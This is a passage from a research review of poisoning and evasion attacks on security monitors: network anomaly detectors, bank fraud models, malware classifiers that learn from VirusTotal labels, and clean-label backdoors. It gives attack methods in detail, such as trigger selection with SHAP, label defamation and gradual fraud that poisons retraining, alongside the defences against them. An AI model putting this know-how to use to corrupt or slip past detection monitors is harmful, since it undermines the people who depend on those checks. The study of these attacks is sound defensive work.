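The same group had already found in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008) that letting PCA use more directions did not help. Their remedy, also called ANTIDOTE, changes how the detector measures variation. Ordinary PCA uses variance, which squares each reading's distance from the mean, so a few extreme readings can dominate it. ANTIDOTE instead looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the readings from their median.

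For the invented readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 40, the standard deviation rises to 13.7, while the median absolute deviation stays at 1. ANTIDOTE also uses medians to set its alarm threshold, with a bell-like curve that allows for more extreme values than the normal curve.

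Rubinstein and colleagues report that poisoning had little effect on this detector and that it performed almost as well as ordinary PCA when there was no attack. However, an attacker who can alter more than half of the readings can also move the median, and a slow attack that lasts all week affects many readings.

Another approach is to restrict what the attacker can contribute. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* examines a simpler monitor, which measures each new record's distance from a moving average of past ones. Its mathematical bounds show that poisoning works if the attacker is unconstrained, but that suitable constraints, such as a cap on the attacker's share of the traffic, can make it arbitrarily difficult. In practice, the cap is hard to enforce when the operator can't tell which traffic belongs to the attacker.

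### Monitors that never stop learning

Recent research has moved from weekly retraining towards detectors that update continuously, partly in response to attackers. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes change in network data as permanent and partly adversarial, because intruders alter their tactics when security teams start to track them.

Continuous learning can also make poison last longer. The detector in the Abilene study trained only on the previous week's data, so an attacker had to keep supplying chaff. Many newer systems keep past examples in a replay buffer and train on them again at every update so that the model doesn't forget old attacks. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a mislabelled example in this buffer does its damage again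 at each update, for as long as it stays there.

An attacker might also use poisoned data to stop a detector from learning anything new. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, call such data "learning blockers". The model can perform normally in current tests, because the damage appears only when it is given data from a later round of training. Their work concerns continually trained neural networks in general, but an intrusion monitor with this defect might keep recognising old attacks but fail to learn new ones.

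Alarms designed to detect changes in data do not reliably warn of poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of detectors for networks of connected devices, found that none of the alarms during label-flipping attacks coincided with a poisoned record.

In *METANOIA*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) try to build protection into the learning process. Their detector learns from records of which programs accessed which files and connections, and it carries suspicion forward from one event to later ones so that it won't learn an intruder's behaviour as normal. This matters even when nobody is trying to poison the model, because an intruder who stays quietly in a network for months adds to the activity that the monitor learns as normal.

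## Fraud detection: learning from the model's own verdicts

A fraud model that labels its own training data learns from each theft it misses as a legitimate payment, unless a complaint corrects the label before the next retraining. Microsoft's AI security guidance describes the general process, in which malicious data that a system first treats with low confidence can become trusted over time.

### Labels that arrive late

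Suppose a thief takes money from an account on day 1 and the customer disputes the payment on day 40. A bank that retrains its model every week will have trained on the wrong label five times before the dispute, and one that retrains every two weeks will have done so twice. Both can use the right label on day 42, but by then the poisoned models may have let through more thefts and mislabelled those too. If the customer never notices a theft, its label stays wrong.

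The bank could train only on older payments, for instance those made at least 60 days ago. The labels would be more reliable, but the model would learn about each new kind of fraud two months late. Adding confirmed frauds straight away would solve only part of the problem, because the training data would then include recent frauds but no recent legitimate payments to compare them with.

Online shops have a similar delay. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* (2021) describes a model that predicts whether a customer will pay for an order. The shop treats unpaid orders as fraud, so an attacker can change an order's label by paying late or going through customer support. F-Secure's *Data poisoning in action* describes a simpler method, in which the attacker pays for orders similar to ones they later intend to leave unpaid. In this clean-label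 attack, the attacker has to guess which orders the model will treat as similar.

In the demonstration that Help Net Security reports, 12 poisoned orders were enough to make a support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary between two classes, misjudge targeted orders. A linear model needed 21. It took 100 poisoned orders to reduce each model's overall accuracy, from 91.5 to 56 per cent for the linear model and from 95 to 81.5 per cent for the support vector machine. The researchers generated the small dataset themselves and used an optimisation method to choose the poisoned orders, so these counts are weak evidence of how many an attacker would need against a real shop.

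### What a thief can and can't choose

A thief who submits a bank transfer chooses the amount, the time and the recipient. The model also uses features that the bank computes from the customer's history, such as the number of payments to the same recipient in the past 30 days, or the gap between this amount and the customer's average. To control these features, the thief would have to find a series of real payments that produces the values they want. Attackers of image classifiers don't have this problem, because they can alter each pixel directly.

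Thieves also have no private way to test a payment against the bank's model. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, a study of evasion in card payments, point out that every test is a real transaction and that the thief may lose the card if the test fails. But a fraudulent payment that gets past the automatic checks doesn't have to look legitimate to a person, because investigators see only the most suspicious payments.

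Once the bank accepts a fraudulent payment, the payment becomes part of the victim's history. If a customer has made ten payments of €200 in a month, a transfer of €400 is €200 above the average. If the bank has since accepted four fraudulent transfers of €300, the average is about €229, and the same transfer is only €171 above it. If all the fraudulent transfers go to the same recipient, that recipient is also familiar by the fifth. The thief gains this advantage immediately, without retraining. Because the model's parameters stay the same, this is evasion rather than data poisoning, although the deception builds up over time as poisoning does.

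### Thirty customers of an Italian bank

Paladini and colleagues simulated an attack that combines both effects. They used anonymised transfers from one Italian bank, 583,920 from 2012–13 and 470,950 from 2014–15. Experts had checked the transfers by hand and found only legitimate payments, so the team added artificial frauds to both sets, and a few real ones to the later set, until frauds made up about 1 per cent of each.

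They trained six detectors on the later data. Four were standard models: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The fifth, XGBoost, builds its trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. The sixth, an active-learning model, combined the random forest with a network that looks for unusual payments. The attacker trained a surrogate model on the earlier data and used it to screen each planned transfer before submitting it, and the surrogate rejected about nine in ten.

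Each simulation covered 30 randomly chosen victims and two months of payments. The detectors retrained every week or every two weeks and gave older payments less weight, using the formula w = e^(−t/k), where t is a payment's age in hours and k is 4,380 hours (about half a year). A payment kept about 74 per cent of its weight after eight weeks, so poisoned payments from the start of the attack still influenced the detectors at the end.

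Paladini and colleagues tested three levels of attacker knowledge and averaged the results of three simulations for each setting. At every level, the attacker could see the victims' past payments. The table shows the range across the six detectors and three strategies, from cautious to greedy, with retraining every two weeks.

| What the attacker knows about the detector | Victims the bank protected | Total stolen |
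|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54–91% | €41,995–€349,876 |
| Its features and retraining schedule | 53–90% | €50,892–€388,342 |
| Everything | 0% | €213,026–€1,029,231 |

Paladini and colleagues summarise the first two rows by saying that the bank detected the attacks 55 to 91 per cent of the time. These are percentages of victims, and the bank protects a victim only after it catches a fraudulent transfer. Against the random forest, a greedy attacker with no knowledge lost access to 27 of the 30 accounts on average but still took €65,107.

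The choice of detector affected the amount stolen more than the attacker's knowledge of its features and schedule did. The same greedy attacker, again with no knowledge, took €349,876 from a bank that used the support vector machine, more than five times as much. Knowing the features and schedule consistently helped the attacker only against the random forest.

All six detectors had unusually low thresholds for flagging a payment. They caught more than 90 per cent of ordinary frauds but also flagged between 4 and 9 per cent of legitimate payments. A bank that couldn't delay so many legitimate payments would set a higher threshold, and would probably lose more to this attack.

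The assumptions about the attacker are harder to accept. Lunghi and colleagues criticise earlier attacks of this type because the thief must install malware on each victim's device to watch past payments, which is much harder than stealing a card. They cite evidence that most card thieves ignore the cardholder's habits before the first fraud. Many card systems also use the payment terminal's history, which malware on the customer's device wouldn't reveal. In the Italian study, Paladini and colleagues trained the surrogate on older payments from the same bank, and they acknowledge that they didn't test one trained on a different bank's data. Their results therefore apply best to organised groups that defraud a few well-chosen customers.

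### How much of the loss comes from poisoning?

The headline losses include everything the attacker stole, whether or not retraining contributed. To separate the causes, a researcher would have to run the attack three times: once with both the model and the customers' histories frozen (loss E), once with only the histories updating (loss H), and once with both updating (loss F). Evasion alone would account for E, the altered histories for H − E, and poisoning for F − H. Paladini and colleagues report only F, because every detector in their experiment retrained.

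The timing of the losses seems to point to poisoning as the cause. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the amount stolen grew by an average of 21 to 128 per cent a week. If it doubled every week for eight weeks, only about 1 per cent of the total would be stolen in the first two weeks, before the model was first retrained. But the simulated attacker deliberately started with small amounts and raised them, so the losses might have grown even if the model had never been retrained.

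Other results suggest a smaller role for poisoning. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference in the attack's success between detectors retrained every week and those retrained every two weeks, although the weekly ones learn from the poison twice as often. The main exception was the neural network facing an attacker with full knowledge, where weekly retraining nearly doubled the losses.

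The number of poisoned payments was also very small. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the poisoning rate was between 0.011 and 0.024 per cent, or roughly 55 to 114 payments in a dataset of 475,767. About 4,850 payments in the dataset were labelled as fraud. So few poisoned payments probably didn't change how the model classified payments in general, although they may have changed how it classified payments that closely resembled them.

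In a master's thesis from the same university, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Ventura tested raising the amount of each payment, raising the number of payments, and doing both, against 15 victims and eight detectors. Raising only the amount worked well, especially when the detector retrained every two weeks. Raising the number of payments was harder and more noticeable.

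The destination of the money had a larger effect. With full knowledge and a cautious strategy, Ventura's attacker took between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million through transfers within Italy, but only about €70,000 to €175,000 through transfers abroad, which the detectors treated as more suspicious. The detectors retrained every one or two weeks, so these results can't show how much the attacker would have stolen from a model that never changed.

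The evidence shows at most that the attack as a whole works in simulation. Poisoning may well make the attack more profitable, but these figures don't show by how much, and the €1 million is best read as an upper limit on what poisoning contributed.

### Training on artificial frauds

If most of the loss depends on the thief getting the first few payments past the detector, the bank can reduce the loss by making the detector harder to evade. To do this, Paladini and colleagues created artificial frauds from real payments. They kept the amount and time, which a careful thief would copy from the victim's habits, and changed details that are harder to copy, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection. They then ran the altered payments through the detector, added the ones it missed to the training data with the label "fraud", and retrained the detector. The bank repeats these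 steps each time it retrains.

The table shows the average reduction in the amount stolen across the three strategies, again with retraining every two weeks.

| Detector | Attacker knows nothing | Attacker knows features and schedule | Attacker knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 6% | 56% | 24% |
| Logistic regression | 75% | 72% | 56% |
| Neural network | 57% | 65% | 35% |
| Random forest | 93% | 83% | 70% |
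| Support vector machine | 91% | 86% | 73% |
| XGBoost | 99% | 100% | 76% |

An attacker who knew everything, including the defence, still avoided detection almost every time. But fewer payments got through, and losses fell by 18 to 84 per cent, depending on the detector and strategy.

The active-learning model benefited least from the defence. In one setting, its losses rose by 31.89 per cent, from €46,622 to €61,491. (This figure appears as a reduction in the paper's introduction, but the results show an increase.) The model was already one of the hardest to steal from without the defence, so there was less room for improvement. The increase may also be partly due to chance. Paladini and colleagues attribute swings in another test, some just as large, to the random choice of victims.

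The defence increased false positives by between 13.37 and 82.72 per cent, depending on the detector. A bank that wrongly flags 500 of every 10,000 legitimate payments would flag between 567 and 914 with the defence in place. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often such attacks happen, because the bank would inconvenience the extra customers every day, even when nobody was attacking it.

The defence also worked better against first attempts than later ones. With the support vector machine, it cut the total takings of a greedy attacker who knew nothing about the detector by 91 per cent, but the remaining takings grew faster each week than they had without the defence. Paladini and colleagues conclude that a detector is already poisoned once it has accepted the first fraudulent payment. The victim's altered history could also explain the pattern, since each accepted payment makes the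 next look more normal.

They also tried removing outliers, meaning records unlike the rest, from the training data. Neither method they tested helped consistently, because the attacker had designed the fraudulent payments to resemble the victim's own. Conventional adversarial training, which adds small mathematical disturbances to the model's inputs, didn't help much either. The disturbances were designed for images and probably don't resemble anything a thief could produce by submitting real payments.

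These results depend on the bank starting with clean training data and knowing roughly how the attacker works. Paladini and colleagues leave open what would happen if the attacker changed methods specifically to defeat the defence.

### Backdoors in payment histories

Some banks' models read a customer's payments as a sequence, much as a language model reads words. In *Hiding Backdoors Within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in models that read sequences of merchant category codes, which record the type of business that received each payment. The trigger was a rarely used code, or a pair of codes, at the end of the sequence. A customer could plausibly produce it by shopping at an unusual type of business.

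The models predicted a customer's age group, whether the customer was married, or whether the customer would leave the bank. None was designed to detect fraud. Ermilova and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of the training data with the opposite labels, a rate several hundred times higher than in the Italian simulations.

They also wanted the backdoor to survive a simple check in which the bank compares a new model's answers with a trusted model's. Some of their poisoned models had exactly the same accuracy as the clean ones on ordinary histories. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models that predicted marital status gave the attacker's answer 82 to 86 per cent of the time, but those that predicted departures did so only 41 to 67 per cent of the time. A clean model gets 36 to 45 per cent of those cases wrong anyway, so some of the backdoors achieved very little.

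Two of the three methods required more than poisoned data. In one, the attacker retrained only the numbers that represent the rare codes. In the other, the attacker added a separate component to recognise the trigger and switch to a different answer. A supplier or an insider could make either change, but a customer couldn't. Even the clean models were right only 55 to 64 per cent of the time, so the study is better evidence that a backdoor can be hidden in this kind of model than that a thief could plant one in a working fraud detector.

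### Models that several banks train together

Banks that can't share customer data can train a fraud model jointly through federated learning, in which they send model updates instead of records. A dishonest participant, or a hacker inside one bank, can poison the local data or alter the updates. The other banks can't inspect the records behind an update, whereas a vendor that had pooled the records could. Banks also have different customers, so an unusual update may be legitimate.

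*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, lists several ways to exploit this. An attacker can nudge the model in the same direction each round until the errors add up, alter only a few influential parameters, or plant a backdoor that affects credit approval or fraud screening. The survey covers methods that could apply to finance as well as those tested on financial tasks, so inclusion doesn't mean anyone has used a method against a bank. Zeng and colleagues also note that many defences have been tested only on simplified data, and that banks' private datasets make results hard to reproduce.

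Some recent studies of poisoning a single company's model use cruder attacks. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), poisoning reduced an insurance-fraud model's recall from 88 to 47 per cent and its accuracy from 97.2 to 74.5 per cent. The reported scores imply that the share of flagged claims that were fraudulent fell from about 79 to 38 per cent. An insurer's investigators would probably notice that most of their cases were now false alarms, whereas the simulated thief at the Italian bank affected only a handful of customers.

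Reliable accounts of successful poisoning at financial companies are much harder to find. Ganda's *Understanding Poisoning Attacks and Countermeasures for Machine Learning*, a consultancy's blog post, claims that 340,000 poisoned records cost Microsoft's Azure fraud system $12 million in 2024. The post credits a Microsoft article without linking to it, and no primary source has been found.

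## Malware detection: labels borrowed from other tools

A malware classifier learns from millions of files, too many for analysts to label by hand, so developers commonly use the verdicts of existing antivirus products as labels. Many use VirusTotal, a Google service that scans each uploaded file with more than 70 antivirus engines and lists the ones that flag it. The developer picks a threshold, often about ten engines, and labels a file malicious if at least that many flag it.

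*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found borrowed labels throughout the public datasets that researchers use to build detectors. EMBER takes its labels from VirusTotal's results, the Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge from a single vendor, and SOREL-20M from several security sources. Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, and subscribers can obtain the uploaded files and their verdicts.

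Severi and colleagues assumed that attackers couldn't count on false labels because attackers don't control these engines. But an attacker can know what will trigger a detection without controlling the engine.

### A false label on an almost unchanged file

Antivirus engines still depend heavily on signatures, which are patterns of bytes taken from known malware. An attacker may get malware past an engine by altering a few of the bytes that a signature depends on, or get a harmless program flagged by copying those bytes into it.

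A learned model usually bases its score on much more of the file. Suppose a model counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in a million-byte file, so that the average count is about 3,900. Yang and colleagues needed to change only about nine bytes per million, on average, to get malware past a single engine, which can't alter any count by more than nine. The model's input is therefore almost the same as before, but the file now has the opposite label.

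If the developer trains on enough of these copies, the model learns to apply the false label to similar files, including the unaltered original. The attack works only if the model can't easily distinguish the copies from the original. If the altered bytes stand out in the model's features, the model can learn to associate the false label with those bytes and still classify the original correctly.

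A malware author would use this method to get altered copies of the malware past antivirus engines. The copies would be labelled harmless, and these false labels would poison a detector trained on them so that it accepts the original. A dishonest software company could do the reverse to a rival by getting altered copies of the rival's program labelled malicious, so that a later detector blocks the genuine one. Yang and colleagues call this defamation.

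When the threshold is ten engines, defaming a rival's program is easier than getting well-known malware labelled benign. Copies of the rival's program need only ten detections out of about 70, whereas the malware may start with more than 50, and its author would have to eliminate over 40 of them.

### Harmless Android apps with malicious labels

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) studied defamation on Android in *Trust Under Siege*. They added a small, inert piece of known malware to harmless apps, in a part of the app that the antivirus engines scan but three widely used feature extractors ignore. A feature extractor turns an app into the numbers that a model learns from, so the addition did not change those numbers.

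The team uploaded 160 altered apps, each containing a known malicious item, to VirusTotal, where an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagged each one. As a control, they uploaded 20,284 apps that they had taken apart and rebuilt without adding the malicious item, and no engine flagged any of them. The engines had some reason to flag the altered apps, but a developer who treats that finding as proof that the whole app is malware makes an error. A developer who requires ten detections would label an app with 13 as malware, while one who requires 20 would not.

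Lan and colleagues kept the number of altered uploads small to avoid contaminating other people's datasets, and VirusTotal agreed to delete the 160 apps. They simulated the poisoning itself, with TikTok as the target. They created variants by changing one number at a time in the app's features, labelled these variants as malware and added them to a training set of about 32,000 apps. The table shows how often the retrained models misjudged the genuine TikTok app at two alarm thresholds, which allowed false positive rates of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

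| Features and model | 5 variants, 1% false positives | 5 variants, 0.1% false positives | 100 variants, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Drebin, neural network | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Five variants made up only 0.015 per cent of the training set. The stricter threshold protected some models, and the support vector machine never misjudged TikTok at that threshold, even with 1,000 variants. But without poisoning, the same model caught only 57 per cent of malware at the stricter threshold, compared with 92.5 per cent at the looser one.

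These results are for a single app, and the variants existed only as numbers. A real attacker would have to build apps that produced similar numbers and also triggered the antivirus engines. Lan and colleagues demonstrated the labelling and the poisoning separately but did not run the whole attack from upload to retrained model.

They also simulated an availability attack, in which assorted harmless apps labelled as malware made up 1 per cent of the training set. At the stricter threshold, recall fell from 55 to 43 per cent for the neural network, but only from 85 to 84 per cent for the boosted trees. The neural network's recall varied so much between training runs (a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points) that the size of its drop is uncertain.

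One of the defences tested compares each record's label with the labels of the most similar records. At the looser threshold, this did little to protect TikTok, because the poisoned variants were similar to one another and had the same false label, so each one's label matched those of its neighbours. At the stricter threshold, the defence reduced the MalScan model's recall from 67 to 18.5 per cent even when there was no attack.

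### Thirteen engines, eight detectors

The Android attack relies on a part of the app that the learned model ignores, so the model's developer could weaken the attack by extracting features from that part too. Yang and colleagues tried to design an attack that does not rely on the model ignoring part of the program. They worked with Windows programs, tested both defamation and getting malware accepted, and assumed that the attacker knows nothing about the learned model.

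Their dataset contained 241,070 files, about half of them malware. They ran 13 antivirus engines on their own computers and trained eight detectors, which used six kinds of features, such as byte statistics, instruction sequences and images made from a file's contents.

The first attacks targeted each antivirus engine separately. On average, an engine missed 91 per cent of the altered malware, and even the most resistant one missed 83 per cent. Making harmless files look malicious worked against ten of the 13 engines, which flagged an average of 86 per cent of the altered files. If the other three count as zero, the average falls to 66 per cent.

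Yang and colleagues then labelled each file "malicious" if any of the 13 engines detected it and "harmless" if none did. They chose 60 targets, 30 malicious and 30 harmless, that the clean detectors had all classified correctly. For each target they added between 5 and 100 altered copies to the training data, then retrained the detectors from scratch.

| Altered copies per target | Poisoned share of training data | Malware accepted | Harmless files blocked | All targets misjudged |
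|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.220% | 54.2% | 58.3% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.404% | 69.6% | 71.3% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.955% | 83.7% | 80.4% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 1.874% | 85.4% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 3.711% | 96.7% | 87.5% | 92.1% |

With 100 copies per target, the average attack success rate was 92.08 per cent. Yang and colleagues give the poisoning rate as 0.06 per cent, but that counts only the copies for one target. The copies for all 60 targets were in the same training set and made up 3.711 per cent of it. An attacker with only one target would need far fewer files, and a separate test supports this, though only for two programs. The team poisoned the detectors against one program at a time, first the WannaCry ransomware and then the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus product. At 0.06 per cent, all eight detectors misjudged both.

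With 25 or more copies per target, but not with 5 or 10, the attack got malware accepted more often than it got harmless files blocked. This happened even though the labelling rule made a false "harmless" label much harder to obtain. Yang and colleagues think the reason is that the harmless files needed larger changes to set off several engines, so the detectors could more easily tell the copies from the originals.

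Routine testing would probably have missed the attack. The detectors' average F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged files that are malicious, fell only from 97.43 to 97.37 per cent.

The team also tried six published defences at the highest poisoning rate. The strongest, which discards records according to how well the model fits them, still left a reported average attack success rate of 82.14 per cent (the paper's results for the eight detectors average 82.92 per cent). Most of the defences look for records that stand out, but the copies used in the attack closely resemble ordinary files. Yang and colleagues suggest limiting the number or weight of near-identical files instead. They didn't test this, but it seems promising because the attack depends on many copies of the same program.

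Finally, they submitted all 60 altered files to VirusTotal. The average number of detections for the harmless files rose from 0 to 25.90, well above the usual threshold of about ten, so a developer who trusted VirusTotal would label them malicious. The average for the malware fell from 52.40 to 29.43, which is still above the threshold, so those files would get the correct label and the attack would fail at that point.

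Yang and colleagues estimate that an attacker could get malware past some 70 engines by changing about 0.063 per cent of a file. They reached this figure by multiplying the average change for one engine by 70, and they acknowledge that it doesn't prove malware could get past all of VirusTotal. The test on a real multi-engine service therefore confirmed only the danger to harmless software, while getting malware accepted remains a potential risk.

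### Would the files reach a vendor's training data?

In both studies, the researchers added the poisoned records to the training data themselves. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023) had done the same in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, reversing the labels on 10 and then 20 per cent of their training records. Yang and colleagues say that their results depend on the developer collecting the attacker's files. Developers who use VirusTotal's verdicts to train a separate model are more likely victims than antivirus vendors. Lan and colleagues don't assume that vendors retrain their main engines on VirusTotal submissions.

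Even those developers may not collect both kinds of poison. Lan and colleagues explain that dataset builders often take malware from VirusTotal but harmless programs from vetted sources such as the Google Play Store. Such a developer might collect a defamed copy of a rival's program, because it would look like malware. Altered malware with a false "harmless" label wouldn't enter the training data, though, because the developer doesn't get harmless files from VirusTotal. The danger is greater for a developer who takes both kinds of file from VirusTotal.

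A developer may also collect only a sample of what people upload. If it takes a random tenth of new files, it will get about ten of an attacker's 100 copies. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, ten copies per target gave an attack success rate of 70 per cent. The attacker could upload more, but a surge of similar files is easier to notice.

The labels may also change before training. Yang and colleagues mention that a developer might rescan files later, remove duplicates, check where files came from or review some by hand. They didn't test their attack against any of these measures. They recommend running suspicious files in an isolated environment to see what the files do, particularly when the engines give different results or a file's label suddenly changes. This would help with an inert addition to a harmless app, because the app would still behave normally.

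Yang and colleagues don't say how many developers already take these precautions, so it's unclear how likely such an attack would be to succeed against a commercial product.

### The ransomware variants on VirusTotal

MITRE ATLAS lists a real case called "VirusTotal Poisoning", which PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS records, dates to 2020. According to AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples within a short time. The samples' code was between 74 and 98 per cent similar, and they all had the same compile time, which is when source code is turned into a runnable file. The researchers concluded that someone had used an automatic tool to make the variants from one original. Many of the variants didn't run,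 but several vendors still classified them as that ransomware.

None of the published accounts shows that a model changed. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* says the samples "poisoned the dataset" that models use to identify the ransomware. A copy of the record hosted by Hack Liberty instead refers to poisoning of the models themselves, and lists its source as "None". To show that a model changed, someone would have had to train it with and without the variants and compare its decisions. The record mentions no such test.

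The labels weren't clearly false either. A broken copy of ransomware can't lock anyone's files, but it still consists largely of ransomware code, and blocking it does no harm. The uploader's motive is unknown. They may have wanted to corrupt training data or to check which variants the engines would miss. The case is good evidence that vendors will label large numbers of machine-made files, including ones that don't work, but not that any model was poisoned.

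### Planted false alarms and the accusations against Kaspersky

There is stronger field evidence that somebody has deliberately made harmless software look malicious. In March 2013, many Microsoft customers complained that the company's antivirus program had quarantined printer code. Dennis Batchelder, who ran Microsoft's anti-malware research, found that someone had inserted malicious code into a legitimate file. Microsoft had classified the altered file as malicious, and its software then blocked the genuine one because the two were similar. Over the next few months, his team found thousands of other legitimate files altered in the same way.

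Other vendors had the same problem. AVG received waves of such files about four times a year for four years, and Avast found a large range of altered network drivers. *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (Eugene Kaspersky, 2015) describes how in 2012 Kaspersky Lab received several dozen altered copies of legitimate programs, including the Steam games client, and stored them in its malware database. When the programs' makers released genuine updates, Kaspersky's products flagged the updates because they resembled the stored copies.

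In August 2015 Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees had accused Kaspersky Lab of attacks of this kind. In the story, which iTnews ran as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, they described a secret campaign of more than ten years against Microsoft, AVG, Avast and others. They claimed that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller competitors he accused of copying his software.

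There is good evidence that the attacks happened, but the allegation that Kaspersky carried them out remains unproven. Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever conducting a secret campaign to trick competitors into false positives and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the printer incident, and the former employees wouldn't describe any specific attack in detail. Microsoft, AVG and Avast had already said that unknown parties had tried to induce false positives, but they declined to comment on whether Kaspersky was responsible. Antivirus vendors discussed the attacks at a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013 but didn't identify a culprit.

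Kaspersky Lab acknowledges an experiment in 2010, which it made public at the time. According to Reuters, the company created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal it considered them malicious, and within a week and a half as many as 14 other security companies had flagged them too. Kaspersky Lab says it used 20 files and wanted to draw attention to vendors who copied verdicts without examining the files.

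Boris Sharov, chief executive of Kaspersky's Russian competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar test. His company sent a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files and said they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged them, and a week later half of the products did. Sharov doubted the anonymous allegations against Kaspersky and questioned their timing.

These experiments show a weakness in labeling files by how many engines flag them. If 14 vendors copy one company's verdict, that one verdict is enough to meet a threshold of ten engines. Some vendors also license each other's engines, so several detections may come from the same signature. Yang and colleagues' test averaged 25.90 detections, but nobody has reported how many were independent.

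It is also unclear whether any of the attacks before 2014 changed a trained model. The accounts from Microsoft and Kaspersky describe comparing new files with stored malware, a method that can go wrong in the same way without any machine learning. But they show that altered copies of genuine programs could get into vendors' own databases and cause the originals to be blocked on customers' computers.

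By 2015 several companies had changed their systems. AVG said the bad samples stopped after it introduced filters and improved its engine. Kaspersky changed its detection algorithms, and security executives told Reuters that vendors had become less willing to accept a competitor's verdict. Sharov said that a good vendor also tests against a large collection of known clean files, but that no company can collect every clean file. A vendor today might also compare the verdicts of several machine-learning models before it accepts a new file for training. But correcting false labels does not protect against poisoned files that are labeled correctly.

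## Backdoors in which every label is correct

A clean-label backdoor in a malware detector relies on harmless programs that antivirus products label correctly. These programs share an unusual combination of properties, such as a certain file size and certain version numbers. This combination is the trigger, which the attacker later gives to malware.

Suppose a combination of features occurs in only four files in a training set, two harmless and two malicious. The detector learns nothing useful from it. If an attacker adds 200 harmless files with the combination, 202 of the 204 files that have it are harmless, or 99 per cent, and the detector can learn to treat it as a sign that a file is harmless. Malware with the combination still has its suspicious features, though, so the backdoor works only if the combination outweighs them.

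Severi and colleagues define an ideal backdoor mathematically. Let F be a detector trained on clean data and F_b the poisoned one, each giving 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "harmless". For any ordinary file x, and any malware file x_t that carries the trigger:

F_b(x) = F(x),  F(x_t) = 1,  F_b(x_t) = 0

F_b(x) = F(x) means that the clean and backdoored detectors agree on ordinary files. The requirement that F(x_t) = 1 separates a backdoor from evasion, because an attacker whose trigger already fooled the clean detector would not need to poison it.

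### Choosing the trigger

The attacker has to find features that strongly affect the detector's decisions, and can use feature attribution to do so. Feature attribution divides a model's score for one file among the file's features. Each feature's share is positive if it pushed the score towards "malicious" and negative if it pushed it towards "harmless". SHAP, a widely used method, calculates the shares with a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players.

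Severi and colleagues added up each feature's SHAP values over many files to see how much the detector relied on it. They then chose the trigger's values in two ways. In the first, they took the most influential features and gave each a value that was rare, or that the detector didn't associate with either class, so that little other data contradicted the poison. In the second, they looked for a combination that many real harmless files already shared, adding one feature at a time and checking that each new value fitted the earlier ones.

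### Six thousand files among 600,000

The main experiments used EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled Windows programs for training, half of them malware. Each program has 2,351 features. Severi and colleagues also attacked detectors trained on 10,000 PDF files and on about 129,000 Android apps. They report the detector's accuracy on malware with the trigger, so the attack success rates below are 100 per cent minus that figure.

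| Limits on the attacker | Files and detector | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 8-feature trigger | Windows, boosted trees | 1% | 97% |
| None, 32-feature trigger | Windows, neural network | 1% | 95% |
| No access to the detector, only a surrogate | Windows, boosted trees | 1% | 82% |
| 17 usable features, can only query the detector | Windows, boosted trees | 1% | 55% |
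| 17 usable features, a surrogate and a fifth of the training data | Windows, boosted trees | 1% | 11% |
| The same | Windows, boosted trees | 4% | 40% |
| 30-feature trigger that keeps files working | PDF, random forest | 1.5% | 79% |
| The same, with a surrogate | Android, support vector machine | 2% | 57% |

A larger trigger can make up for fewer poisoned files. With 1,500 poisoned files, or 0.25 per cent of the training set, an 8-feature trigger got 69 per cent of malware past the boosted trees, and a 16-feature trigger got 98 per cent past. Adding more poisoned files did not always help. Against the neural network, one version of the attack with a 16-feature trigger succeeded 79 per cent of the time with 3,000 poisoned files but only 46 per cent with 12,000.

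The boosted trees' accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 per cent on average. A developer who compared the old and new detectors on a standard test set would have had no reason to withhold the new one.

### Keeping the files working

The highest success rates assume that the attacker can set any feature to any value found in harmless files, which real programs don't allow. Most EMBER features come from hashing, which reduces an unlimited variety of items, such as the text inside a program, to a fixed number of counts. It is extremely difficult to work out how to change a program to produce a desired count. Severi and colleagues therefore excluded the hashed features, which left 35 of the original 2,351. They then dropped more because changing one would also change another, which left 17.

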